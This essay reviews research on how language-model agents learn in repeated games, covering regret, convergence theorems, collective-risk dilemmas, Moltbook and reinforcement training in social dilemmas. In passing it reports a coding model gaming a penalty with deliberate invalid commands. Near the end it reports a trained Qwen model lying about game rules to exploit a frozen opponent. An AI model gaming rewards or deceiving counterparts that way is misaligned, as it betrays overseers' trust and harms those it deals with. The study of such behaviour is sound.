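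Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, measured the regret of language models, mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They put the full record of past losses into each prompt and asked the model for its next set of probabilities, without mentioning regret or explaining how to use the record. Regret was sublinear in most cases when losses were random, followed a linear trend or rose and fell in a wave. It was also sublinear in most of the repeated games, which included six standard two-player games and 100 randomly generated games with three or four players. GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than standard learning algorithms with a mathematical guarantee.

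Sublinear regret can still mean slow learning. Over 500 rounds of uniformly random losses, Park and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o's regret grew as $T^{0.85}$, compared with $T^{0.60}$ for a standard algorithm. At those rates, halving average regret takes the algorithm about six times as many rounds and GPT-4o about a hundred times as many. In these longer runs, they gave GPT-4o each action's total loss instead of the full record, which may have made its results worse. In a separate test, the losses alternated between two actions for a while and then stayed high for one of them. GPT-4 did very well with the full record and much worse with totals, which erased the pattern. Many simulations summarise agents' memories to save money and could lose information in the same way.

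Park and colleagues also found two simple cases in which GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo showed no sign of sublinear regret. In one, the lower-loss action alternated as before, but with noise added to the losses. In the other, an adversary looked at the model's probabilities each round and gave a loss of 10 to the likelier action and 0 to the other. A player that chooses deterministically loses 10 every round. The two actions' losses sum to 10 a round, so the better fixed action loses at most 5 a round on average, and the player's regret averages at least 5 a round. Randomising evenly would avoid nearly all of this regret. An opponent trained against a frozen model is in a similar position to this adversary.

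Park and colleagues trace the successes to pre-training, though they call this explanation hypothetical because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data. Training text may contain imperfect evidence of what a person wants, followed by that person's actual choice. For example, a user might click on film A three times, film B eight times and film C five times, then name film B as their favourite in a survey. A model that learns to predict the choice from the evidence has to add up the evidence and allow for noise. Park and colleagues proved that, if the noise is Gaussian and the model is expressive enough, the result is equivalent to a known algorithm with sublinear regret, which adds random noise to each action's total past loss and picks the action with the lowest result. A fitted version of this algorithm predicted GPT-4's choices well where GPT-4's regret was sublinear and poorly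 in the two failures.

Low regret is also a questionable goal in a repeated game, because regret is calculated as if the opponent's moves were fixed. Against a tit-for-tat player that never makes mistakes, an agent that always cooperates earns 3 points a round. Its regret is 2 points a round, because defecting against the same cooperative moves would have earned 5. An agent that always defects has no regret and earns 1 point a round after the first. To do well here, an agent has to predict how its opponent will react over many rounds.

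### When learners reach equilibrium

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that such predictions can lead to equilibrium. If players update by Bayes' rule, always choose a best response to their beliefs, and start with beliefs that give the truth some weight, they learn to predict each other and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003), which generalises a 1997 theorem, shows that such beliefs are hard to have. In a large class of repeated games, no beliefs satisfy a set of natural conditions on what players can learn. Broadly, beliefs that let a player learn any strategy in a given set tend to make the player's own best response fall outside that set. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) shows that an important class of games, which includes coordination games, avoids this problem if players need to be able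 to learn only optimal play.

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, extends this work to language models. A model draws its answers at random, so it does not reliably choose the best response to its beliefs. Kang instead assumes that each agent does two things after every history:

1. It draws one strategy for the opponent at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs.
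2. It plays a best response to that strategy for the rest of the game.

In the earlier example, an agent that gives tit-for-tat a 1% probability would act as if its opponent were playing tit-for-tat in about one round out of a hundred. It would cooperate in those rounds and so produce the evidence that the always-defecting agent never got.

The theorem covers games that continue forever, with a finite number of actions, in which everyone sees all past moves and future payoffs count for less than present ones. It holds that for every $\varepsilon > 0$, with probability one, there is a finite round $T$ such that after every later history $h_t$ the remaining game has an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium $g$ with

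$$d\big(\mu_{h_t},\,\mu^{g}_{h_t}\big)\le\varepsilon, \qquad d(\mu,\nu)=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}2^{-k}\sup_{E\in\mathcal{B}^k}\big|\mu(E)-\nu(E)\big|$$

In an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The distribution $\mu_{h_t}$ gives the probabilities of what the agents will actually do from then on, and $\mu^{g}_{h_t}$ gives the probabilities if they followed $g$. The distance $d$ compares the two distributions on every event $E$ determined by the next $k$ rounds, with less weight for larger $k$. Differences that appear only after the next ten rounds add at most 0.001 to $d$.

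The proof first bounds the loss from acting on a random draw. If $p_j$ is the probability the agent gives strategy $j$, its loss compared with a best response to all its beliefs is at most $1-\sum_j p_j^2$. With two strategies, this bound is 0.18 when the probabilities are 90% and 10%, and about 0.02 when they are 99% and 1%, so the loss disappears as the agent becomes more certain. Kang then uses an older theorem showing that Bayesian predictions become accurate along the path that play follows. Finally, Kang uses Norman's method to show that when players respond nearly optimally to nearly accurate predictions, their play is close to a Nash equilibrium. The method constructs this equilibrium by filling in the reactions that players expect at points the game never reaches.

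### What the theorem assumes

The agents' initial beliefs must contain what Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth, meaning that they give nonzero probability to anything that can really happen. Suppose an agent considers only tit-for-tat and constant defection, both without slips, and meets an opponent that cooperates for 100 rounds and then defects while the agent is still cooperating. The opponent's first move rules out constant defection and its 101st rules out tit-for-tat, so applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero. Allowing for slips avoids this, but the agent would still be choosing between two wrong hypotheses, and its predictions need not become accurate.

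Kang excludes games in which being predictable hurts every player. In one such game, a defender protects one of two sites, an attacker strikes one, and whoever succeeds gets 1 point. Each side can secure an average of half a point by choosing at random, but a side that commits to one site gets nothing if the other responds to that choice. Norman found that learning and optimal play can't coexist in games like this, even along the path of play, because anyone whose behaviour others can learn will lose. Kang allows the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who openly commits to defecting gets 1 point, which is also the lowest payoff an opponent can force on it. Many security problems resemble the two-site game, so the theorem gives no reason to expect simulated attackers and defenders to settle into stable play.

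Agents' predictions also need to be accurate only along the path of play, because requiring accuracy after every conceivable history would bring back Nachbar's impossibility result. Agents can therefore stay wrong about situations that never arise. For example, an impatient agent that always defects against tit-for-tat can be wrong about how its opponent would react to cooperation, and play still looks like the equilibrium in which both sides always defect. Such errors matter when a simulation is meant to test a new rule, because the rule may move play to situations that earlier rounds never reached, where nothing has corrected the agents' beliefs.

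For agents that draw strategies at random, Kang also requires each agent to work from a finite list of possible opponent strategies that includes the true one. Play must eventually narrow the list until, for any given course of action, the agent would get the same payoff against every strategy left on it. If two strategies with different best responses both stay plausible, the agent will keep switching between those responses and may never come close to optimal play.

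Kang argues that agents can learn about one another even while all of them are learning. Each agent has to learn its opponent's complete rule for turning histories into actions, rather than track the opponent's changing moves. That rule includes how the opponent learns, and it is fixed from the start. This is true of agents with frozen weights and instructions, but it stops being true when a developer retrains a model, because the old history then comes from a strategy that no longer exists. The theorem therefore applies much better inside a frozen-policy simulation than to the world the simulation is supposed to forecast.

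### The experiment with Qwen

Kang tested the theory on Qwen 3.5-27B, a small model with public weights, by having two fresh copies play each other in five games. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, the battle of the sexes (the players want to match but prefer different options), a price promotion game between two brands, a game between a helper and a recipient who may stop working, and a game between a seller who chooses a product's quality and a buyer who chooses whether to buy. Each game ran 20 times for at least 200 rounds, and Kang scored rounds 190 to 200.

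Each agent used one of three procedures. The base model chose an action directly, with its reasoning mode switched off. In one-step prediction, the model predicted the opponent's next move and then chose the action it judged best against that move. In posterior-sampling best response, the model guessed the opponent's strategy from a list, and a program then simulated the candidate replies and played the best one.

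All three did well by Kang's lenient standard, which counted any action that belonged to a one-round Nash equilibrium or to a chosen cooperative equilibrium. Every combination of game and procedure scored 100% except the base model in the quality game, which scored 0%. The stricter test counted only moves on the cooperative path that the prompt described, first with known payoffs and then with payoffs that each agent had to infer from noisy rewards.

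| Game | Base and one-step, known payoffs | Sampling, known payoffs | Base, unknown payoffs | One-step, unknown payoffs | Sampling, unknown payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battle of the sexes | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 78.6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 99.5% | 0% | 15% | 72.7% |
| Promotion | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3.6% | 75.9% |
| Helper and recipient | 0% | 99.5% | 5% | 4.5% | 79.1% |
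| Seller and buyer | 0% | 100% | 10% | 5% | 75% |

One-step prediction fails, as the theory implies. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is the best reply to any single move, so an agent that looks one move ahead defects however accurate its prediction is. For such agents, Kang proves convergence only to an equilibrium of the one-round game. Cooperation is worthwhile only for an agent that takes the opponent's later reactions into account.

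The near-perfect scores for sampling are weaker evidence about language models. In the strict test, Kang prompted every agent to "strongly expect" its opponent to play the cooperative strategy. The model could answer by repeating that strategy, and the program did all the planning after that. With unknown payoffs, the program also learned about the rewards. Kang fairly describes the test as measuring whether agents can carry out a cooperative plan once they have favourable beliefs. The test does not show that the model can infer a strategy from moves alone, or that a reasoning model would cooperate without the planner.

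The experiment also fits the theorem imperfectly. Kang verified the condition on the list of strategies for lists of eight. In the prisoner's dilemma, play contradicts every wrong strategy on the list by the fourth round. But that check assumes an opponent who follows the cooperative strategy. The actual opponent was another agent that samples its strategy, so its complete rule includes what it would do after drawing a different one. The prompt also included a warning that the opponent might change strategy and an instruction to give recent rounds more weight. This is sensible in practice, but the theory assumes that the opponent's rule never changes.

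### Where in-context learning runs out

An agent with a limited memory can miss slow patterns. If an opponent defects exactly once every ten rounds, an agent that sees only the last five rounds finds at most one defection among them, which looks like a slip by a tit-for-tat player. The agent would need a longer record to notice the regularity. But the program resends the history each round, so with a full record the total amount of text grows with the square of the number of rounds. In a 500-round game, the model has to read about 125,000 round records. This is why Park and colleagues switched to totals for their longest runs.

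An agent also loses what it has learned when its context is cleared. Kang reset the prompts between runs, so an agent that had played 200 rounds of the promotion game began the next run without anything it had learned about its opponent. A real company would remember a price war and might change its staff, software or strategy as a result. A simulated company can carry a lesson forward only if the program saves the record or the developer retrains the model.

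The range of explanations a model can consider depends on its training. In Xie and Liang's account, the prompt helps the model choose among patterns it learned in pre-training and does not add new ones. Cursor's coding model, for example, learned to issue invalid commands on purpose to avoid a penalty. A simulated supervisor whose training data didn't include this trick could easily interpret each invalid command as a mistake, and more examples would only strengthen that interpretation. Newer models have been trained on more text about strategic behaviour, including that of AI systems, so they should recognise more such tricks, but they will still have trouble with tricks that first appear after a rule changes.

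Kang's theorem guarantees that the round $T$ exists but doesn't limit how late it comes. Kang's own agents had 190 rounds and a strong hint before the scoring began, while the agents in Li and colleagues' news-feed simulation had 20 steps and could remember five. A simulation of that length may end long before its agents have learned to predict each other, and how quickly they learn has to be measured. If a developer retrains its agents in the meantime, the other agents face a new strategy and have to start learning again.

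## How much fixed-weight agents adapt in practice

In theory, agents with fixed weights can learn a lot from the history in their prompts. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham et al., October 2026) measured how much they do learn, using 3,950 games of a collective-risk dilemma that other researchers had designed to study cooperation on climate change.

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and then everyone sees all six contributions. If the pool reaches 120 by the end, the players keep what they have left. If it falls short, all of them lose their savings with probability $p$. A player who has contributed $x_i$ in total to a pool of $X$ has an expected payoff of

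$$u_i = \begin{cases} 40 - x_i & \text{if } X \ge 120 \\ (1-p)(40 - x_i) & \text{if } X < 120 \end{cases}$$

If everyone contributes an equal share of 20 units (2 a round), each player ends with 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player's expected payoff is $40(1-p)$. Equal shares therefore leave the group better off than no contributions when $p$ is above one half, and worse off when it is below.

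Individual incentives change at the same point. When the pool is exactly 120, a player's best deviation is to contribute nothing, which is worth $40(1-p)$. Nobody gains by deviating as long as each player's contribution $x_i$ is at most $40p$, and six such contributions can add up to 120 only if $p$ is at least one half. Below one half, the only Nash equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. Contributing nothing remains an equilibrium at higher risks because no player can fill the pool alone.

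The risk $p$ works like a rule that a government might change, and the prompt states it.

### Contributions that ignore the risk

Huynh and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and non-reasoning versions of Grok 4.20 and Qwen3-235B. A company might use models like these to run many agents cheaply. In every round, each agent received the rules and the full record of contributions. Six copies of the same model played together, ten times at each of 11 risk levels.

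| Average total contribution | No risk | 10% risk | 50% risk | 90% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 or 20 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.1 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 18.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 33.6 | 38.2 |

Four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every positive risk, and their average contributions above and below the switching point differed by at most 0.2 units. In the original experiment, human groups reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%. A simulation built from these four models would not have shown this effect of risk.

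Caution could explain why contributions stayed flat across positive risks. At 10% risk, a sufficiently risk-averse player prefers a guaranteed 20 to a 90% chance of 40. But caution doesn't explain contributing at zero risk, where it only loses money, and four models still contributed about as much as usual. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing at zero risk and a full share at 10%, so it responded to whether there was a risk but not to how large the risk was.

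Two models also wasted money. Qwen3-235B typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so its groups reached the target in only 2 of 110 games. Grok 4.20's groups reached the target by round 7 on average, and each copy then contributed another 13 units.

### Responses to other players

In another 1,000 games, one model played with five partners scripted to always contribute 0, always contribute 2, always contribute 4, or copy the group's average. When the partners always contribute 0, the pool can't exceed 40, and when they always contribute 4, it reaches 200 without the model, so the best response in both cases is to contribute nothing. The best response to the other two scripts is to contribute nothing below the switching point and 20 above it.

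The models contributed something in every one of these games. Play was exactly optimal in 186 of them, and in all 186 the optimum happened to be the usual 20.

This is a harsh standard, because the models weren't told that their partners were following scripts, and contributing early on could be a reasonable way to find out. Their contributions after the outcome was settled are a fairer test. That was usually after round 6, when the pool had either reached 120 or could no longer get there. Claude, Gemini and GPT had almost stopped contributing by then. Qwen contributed another 12.1 units on average beside partners who never contributed and 8.1 beside generous ones, while Grok contributed 11.1 and 16.2 respectively. Some of these late contributions may be due to bad arithmetic, since the agents had to add up the pool themselves. But no belief about the partners could justify them, whereas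 Kang's convergence theorem assumes that agents play a best response to some belief.

The title *Cooperation Without Adaptation* is slightly too strong, because most of the models did adapt to their partners. For every model except Grok, partner type explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions across games with the three fixed-amount scripts. The risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5%, compared with 50% for a perfect best responder. With partners who always contributed 4, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 4.5 units in total, close to ideal for a player that has to learn who its partners are. It also cut its contribution to 10.5 when grouped with five copies of Grok.

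These agents respond to what others have just done, but hardly at all to the size of the risk. Forecasting the effect of a new rule requires agents that respond more to the size of the risk than to others' recent actions.

### Why the risk made so little difference

Hints in the prompt did not cause the agents' contributions. The prompt mentioned "an average of 2 per player per round" and used contributing 2 every round as an example. When Huynh and colleagues deleted both phrases, no model contributed less, and Qwen's average rose from 18.4 to 34.7. They also tried neutral wording, which removed the "climate account", the "disaster" and the statement that the group "must" reach the target, and four models still contributed at zero risk. Even without the hints, a model can divide 120 by six players and ten rounds and settle on 2 as the obvious answer.

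The models could usually work out which plan had the higher average payoff, so miscalculation probably doesn't explain how little they adapted to risk. In separate calls, Huynh and colleagues asked them to compare contributing 2 every round and reaching the target with contributing nothing and missing it. Claude was right every time, Gemini 99% of the time and GPT 84%. At 10% risk, 97% of these three models' answers in rounds 1 and 5 favoured contributing nothing, but the agents that gave those answers contributed 20.1 units on average, compared with 20.3 at 90% risk.

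Weak inference remains plausible for Qwen, which favoured contributing nothing at every risk level, and for Grok, which was right 46% of the time. Even the other three models had help, because the question set out the two plans. A model that compares the plans correctly when given them may not do so when prompted only for a move.

The remaining explanation is that the agents cooperate by default, contributing a fair share unless told otherwise. Huynh and colleagues added a paragraph to the neutral prompt telling each agent that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff".

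| Average total contribution | Neutral wording, no risk | Goal stated, no risk | Goal stated, 10% risk | Goal stated, 90% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Stating the goal nearly eliminated Claude's and Gemini's contributions at zero risk and greatly reduced Qwen's. This fits a default of contributing that instructions can override. However, Claude and Gemini returned to contributing 20 at only 10% risk, which could reflect the same default or strong risk aversion. Only GPT moved from a low contribution at low risk to a full share at high risk.

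The controls thus suggest that the behaviour is a default rather than a response to a hint in the prompt and, for three models, that it doesn't come from an inability to compare payoffs. They don't establish that training created the default. Huynh and colleagues hypothesise that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may encourage models to contribute their share. Running the game on the same model before and after post-training would test this. The researchers also tried only one wording of the goal and never told agents to care about the group, so the effect could come from having any explicit goal or from having a selfish one.

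Anyone simulating firms should take note, because a prompt that describes a firm without saying what it wants may produce an unusually public-spirited one.

### Replacing one model with another

A population can adapt even if no agent in it learns, because operators can replace models that earn little with models that earn more. Huynh and colleagues ran 1,500 games in which two models shared a group in varying proportions, then used the payoffs to calculate which models would spread. In each step of the calculation, an agent compares itself with another and copies that agent's model with probability

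$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is how much more the other agent earns on average. New models arrive rarely, so the whole population usually runs on a single model, and the result is the share of time that each model dominates.

When the population is a single group of six, Qwen dominates 89% of the time at 10% risk, 66% at 50% and 47% at 90%. Selection makes the group less successful. At 90% risk, the group reaches the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% with a model picked at random. In a population of 30 that forms random groups of six, Qwen still wins at 10% risk, but Gemini dominates almost always at 50% and 90% risk, and its groups always reach the target.

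To see why population size matters, suppose one Qwen agent joins a population of Gemini agents at 90% risk. Qwen tends to skip the last contribution, which often makes the group miss the target. When they share a group, Qwen earns 9.52 on average and each Gemini agent earns 9.16, because the player who contributes less always keeps more. In a population of six, only that small lead matters, and a Gemini agent that compares itself with Qwen switches 59% of the time.

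In a population of 30, a Gemini agent meets the newcomer, Qwen, in only 5 of 29 cases and earns 20 in the rest, for an average of about 18.1. Qwen still earns 9.52, so a Gemini agent has about a 1 in 5,500 chance of copying it.

The winner at moderate and high risk changes once the population reaches seven or eight agents. These results held under stronger selection and in larger populations, but not when selection was much weaker or some candidate models were removed. The same five frozen policies can therefore support opposite forecasts, depending on how many agents the researcher includes and how strongly operators respond to earnings.

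### Do agents learn the way people do?

When agents stand in for people, they need to learn at about the same speed and make similar mistakes along the way.

For *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025), del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes repeated a laboratory experiment from 2009 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Six participants forecast the price of a good for 50 rounds and earn more for accurate forecasts. The price $P_t$ depends on their average forecast $\bar f_t$ and a small random term $\varepsilon_t$:

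$$\text{Positive feedback: } P_t = \tfrac{20}{21}(\bar f_t + 3) + \varepsilon_t \qquad \text{Negative feedback: } P_t = \tfrac{20}{21}(123 - \bar f_t) + \varepsilon_t$$

With positive feedback, as in a stock market, people who expect a higher price buy more and push the price up, while with negative feedback, as in farming, producers who expect a higher price grow more and push it down. The equilibrium price is 60 in both cases.

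Repeating the last price works badly as a forecast in the negative-feedback market. If the last price was 70 and everyone forecasts 70, the price falls to about 50.5. If everyone then forecasts 50.5, it rises to 69.1. The distance from the equilibrium price of 60 shrinks by less than 5% a round and takes about 14 rounds to halve. Human participants typically converged within ten rounds, so they were using a better rule. GPT-4 took 10 to 15 rounds to converge, and GPT-3.5 took about 25.

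In positive-feedback markets, prices in the human groups often kept fluctuating around the equilibrium. Prices in the GPT-4 groups quickly settled slightly above it, while those in the GPT-3.5 groups rose and fell in long bubbles. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also estimated how much of the latest price change each forecaster expected to continue. On average, people extended 0.67 of the change with positive feedback and zero with negative feedback. GPT-4 came close to both figures, while GPT-3.5 followed trends more strongly than people did with positive feedback. People also differed more from one another than the agents did.

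All agents saw the full price history, but a memory setting determined how many of their own earlier messages, including their reasoning, they also saw. GPT-4 converged in both markets when it saw three earlier messages, but in neither when it saw only one. A researcher can therefore change how fast a simulated market adapts by changing a setting that has no human counterpart. The number of rounds agents need to adapt is weak evidence of how long people would take, unless someone has matched it against human data.

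Agents can also match people's average choices while learning quite differently. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had 110 people, as well as agents based on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, choose between two options 100 times. They didn't know the payoffs in advance, but after each choice they saw what both options had paid.

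One of the four tasks resembles skipping safety tests under occasional audits. The safe option always yields 0. The risky one yields 1 with 90% probability and otherwise loses 10, for an average loss of 0.1. People chose the risky option 71% of the time, and agents chose it 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and on how the prompt presented the history. Both people and agents behaved as if they gave the rare loss too little weight.

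The agents got there mostly by choosing whichever option had the higher payoff in the previous round. Across the four tasks, this rule matched 78% to 91% of the agents' choices and 67% of people's. In the audit-like task, following the rule means choosing the risky option 90% of the time, because that option does better in 90% of rounds. After a loss of 10, the agents avoided the risky option for one round and then mostly went back to it. People were least wary of it three rounds after a loss and became more wary again later. Horowitz and Plonsky attribute this to people searching for patterns in the outcomes.

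This difference matters once the rule changes. An agent that looks only at which option just won ignores the size of the loss. If the penalty rose from 10 to 100, it would still take the risk 90% of the time, and the simulation would show no effect from a tenfold increase in the fine. Agents in a policy simulation are usually given the fine in their prompts, which should make this failure less likely. Still, checking that agents closely match average human behaviour under the old penalty would not reveal it.

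### Opponents that follow a rule

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared how people and six language models played rock-paper-scissors against two simple bots. One bot repeats its move after a win and, after a loss, switches to the move that beats its previous one. The other repeats its move after a loss and, after a win, switches to the move its previous one beats. The table gives the average of the player's wins minus the bot's, with separate results for three reasoning models.

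| Player | Against the bot that repeats after winning | Against the bot that repeats after losing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | +2.0 | +6.4 |
| Average of the six models | +4.5 | −6.4 |
| OpenAI's o1 | +5.3 | −6.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +7.0 | −20.3 |
| Claude 3.7 with extended thinking | +6.0 | +0.7 |

The models did better than people against the first bot but much worse against the second, which should be very easy to exploit. If the second bot plays rock and loses to paper, it plays rock again, so a player who keeps choosing paper will win every round as long as the bot always follows its rule. People may have succeeded partly by luck, because they tend to repeat a winning move whatever the opponent does. But DeepSeek-R1's heavy losses are hard to reconcile with any real learning about this opponent.

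These reasoning models date from 2024 and early 2025. Current ones reason far better and would probably recognise such a simple pattern. It is less certain that they would act on it without being asked, because Claude Haiku 4.5 often identified the plan with the higher payoff but didn't follow it. Better reasoning also might not make agents more like people. Huynh and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that reasoning models can contribute less than other models in public-goods games, where players share the benefits of what each contributes. Such agents may play closer to a best response but less like a human group.

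### A social network of agents

Moltbook is a social platform where AI agents post, comment and vote. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) analysed activity on the platform from its launch in late January 2026 to 8 February, including 1.8 million comments and some 290,000 posts by 38,830 agents.

To measure whether agents adapt to feedback, they converted each post into a vector that represents its meaning and divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups of ten. In each group, they found the average vector of the three posts with the best scores and of the three with the worst. They then calculated

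$$\text{net progress} = \big[d(\text{next}, \text{worst}) - d(\text{current}, \text{worst})\big] - \big[d(\text{next}, \text{best}) - d(\text{current}, \text{best})\big]$$

where $d$ is the distance between average vectors, and "current" and "next" are the present group of ten posts and the following one. A positive number means that the agent moved towards what the community liked and away from what it disliked. The results centred on zero and looked almost the same when Li, Li and Zhou shuffled the scores at random.

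To test whether agents were influenced by the posts they commented on, Li, Li and Zhou compared each of those posts with the commenter's 20 posts before the comment and 20 posts after it. The later posts were no more similar to the commented post than the earlier ones, and the results largely overlapped with a comparison using random posts from the same day. Individual agents' content changed only modestly over time, with no common direction. They call this individual inertia and attribute how each agent's content develops to its underlying model or initial prompt.

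The evidence for inertia in agents' topics is good, but it doesn't cover everything they do. An agent could learn whom to trust or which offers to avoid without changing what it writes about. Li, Li and Zhou also saw thousands of posts about minting new digital tokens, which suggests that behaviour can spread quickly when there is something to gain. They didn't apply the same measures to human users, and a single comment probably wouldn't change a person's next 20 posts much. Twelve days is also a short time to look for social change.

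Over such a period, Moltbook is close to a frozen-policy simulation run in public. A researcher who copied its agents' models and prompts could probably describe their posts well without simulating retraining, because the real agents weren't changing much. A frozen-policy simulation would also work for a group of deployed Qwen agents, since the copies would skip the last payment just as the real ones do. It would be much less accurate if the agents represent people, because human groups respond to a risk that most of these models ignore.

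Retraining could make the forecast fail just as badly. When Qwen played with five partners who always contributed 2, the group fell short in 47 of 50 games because Qwen did not make its final contribution. At 90% risk, contributing those last 2 units would have raised its expected payoff from 2.2 to 20. Training the model on its earnings in that setting would strongly reward that contribution, but a forecast based on the old weights would still predict failure.

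## What happens when agents are trained in social dilemmas

Training on earnings would probably have made Qwen more cooperative in the collective-risk game. In the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always earns more in the current round, the same training could easily remove whatever cooperation a model starts with. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* by comparing the same models before and after training in three two-player games.

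### Three games and a training rule

One game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Piche and colleagues left the game's name out of the prompt and called the moves A and B, so that a model couldn't just repeat text about the game from its training data.

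In Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls. Each item is worth either 1 or 10 points to an agent, both agents can see all the values, and they always disagree about the value of at least one type. Each agent states how many of each type it wants, without discussion. If they ask for more than there is, they share the items in proportion to their demands. Over many rounds, both do best by leaving each type to whoever values it more.

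Trust-and-Split adds conversation. The agents divide ten coins, and each gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 points each to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other. Each agent sends one message before demanding a share of the coins, and both see the hands and demands afterwards. If they tell the truth and leave all the coins to the winner, the winner gets 100 points and the loser nothing, for an average of 50. If both always demand all ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

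The training rule is a version of group relative policy optimization, a common reinforcement-learning method for language models. The program plays a group of $K$ ten-round games with the same random draws, so that any difference in reward comes from what the agents did. For each round $t$ of game $k$, it adds up the agent's own rewards from that round on, giving later rewards less weight. It then subtracts the average of the same sum in the other games:

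$$A_t^{(k)} = G_t^{(k)} - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{m\neq k}G_t^{(m)}$$

Here $G$ is the discounted sum of rewards and $A$ is the advantage. A positive advantage means the agent did better than usual from that round on, and training makes the text it wrote in that round more likely. A negative advantage makes the text less likely. The rule does not include the other agent's reward or account for the other agent's learning.

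### From cooperation to greed

In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models that Piche and colleagues tested, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, started above the greedy payoff of 1 point a round and gradually fell to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models improved for a while before collapsing to greedy play, while Llama and Gemma started badly and went straight to greedy play. Agents trained on Split No-Comm demanded the maximum of every item, including items they hardly valued. In Trust-and-Split, agents told the truth about their hands and then demanded all the coins, so checking only their messages would not have revealed the greedy play.

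Cooperation is fragile here because defecting against a cooperative partner gains 2 points at once, and the partner's reaction may not outweigh that gain. Suppose the reaction lasts only one round and points in the next round count for 0.9 of points now. A partner's cooperation is worth 3 points to an agent that cooperates, so defecting is the better choice unless it lowers the partner's chance of cooperating next time by more than $2/(0.9\times 3)$, or about 74 percentage points. An untrained model that usually cooperates but retaliates unreliably therefore gives its partner an incentive to learn to defect.

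Piche and colleagues report no difference when games ended at random, which suggests that the result does not depend on players knowing which round is last. Players who know this have no reason to cooperate in the final round, and therefore none in the round before it. A more serious concern is that the models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and trained only on the game. Developers usually train a product on many tasks at once, which could slow or even prevent the drift.

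Cooperation can also fall in models that nobody trained to win games. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of ordinary post-training in seven families of small open models. It compared three versions of each: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a final version trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds. Averaged over six games, showing agents the last 40 rounds instead of the last two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points in the fine-tuned ones and 11 points in the final ones.

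With 40 rounds visible, base models gave up some of their own payoff to benefit others in a version of the prisoner's dilemma 54% of the time when the benefit was highest, compared with 16% after fine-tuning and 12% in the final versions. This counts against Huynh and colleagues' suggestion that post-training makes models contribute by default. The evidence isn't decisive, because the prompts asked agents to care about long-run payoffs, which Huynh and colleagues' standard prompt did not. The base models' rate also stayed between 53% and 54% when the benefit fell by more than half, so they may have been choosing almost at random. If so, post-training might have taught the models to respond to the game, rather than made cooperative models selfish.

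### One frozen agent and one learning agent

In most of these experiments, both players learn at the same time. To see what happens to a model that doesn't learn, Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B to play Trust-and-Split against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. Qwen did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit the larger model, and the gap between their rewards then widened.

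Qwen exploited GPT-OSS-120B partly by lying about the rules of rock-paper-scissors. When it held scissors against rock, Qwen would claim that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that its opponent should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B went along with this. In the example that Piche and colleagues examined, its reasoning dealt with arithmetic and not with the possibility that the other player was deceiving it. Qwen also learned to exploit a frozen GPT-5 nano after about 150 steps, but they ran that experiment only once because of the cost, while the GPT-OSS-120B result is an average over three runs.

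Each run took about 56 hours on a single GPU. If GPT-OSS-120B represented a deployed negotiator, a forecast of its earnings that assumed untrained opponents could be wrong within days of someone deciding to train against it.

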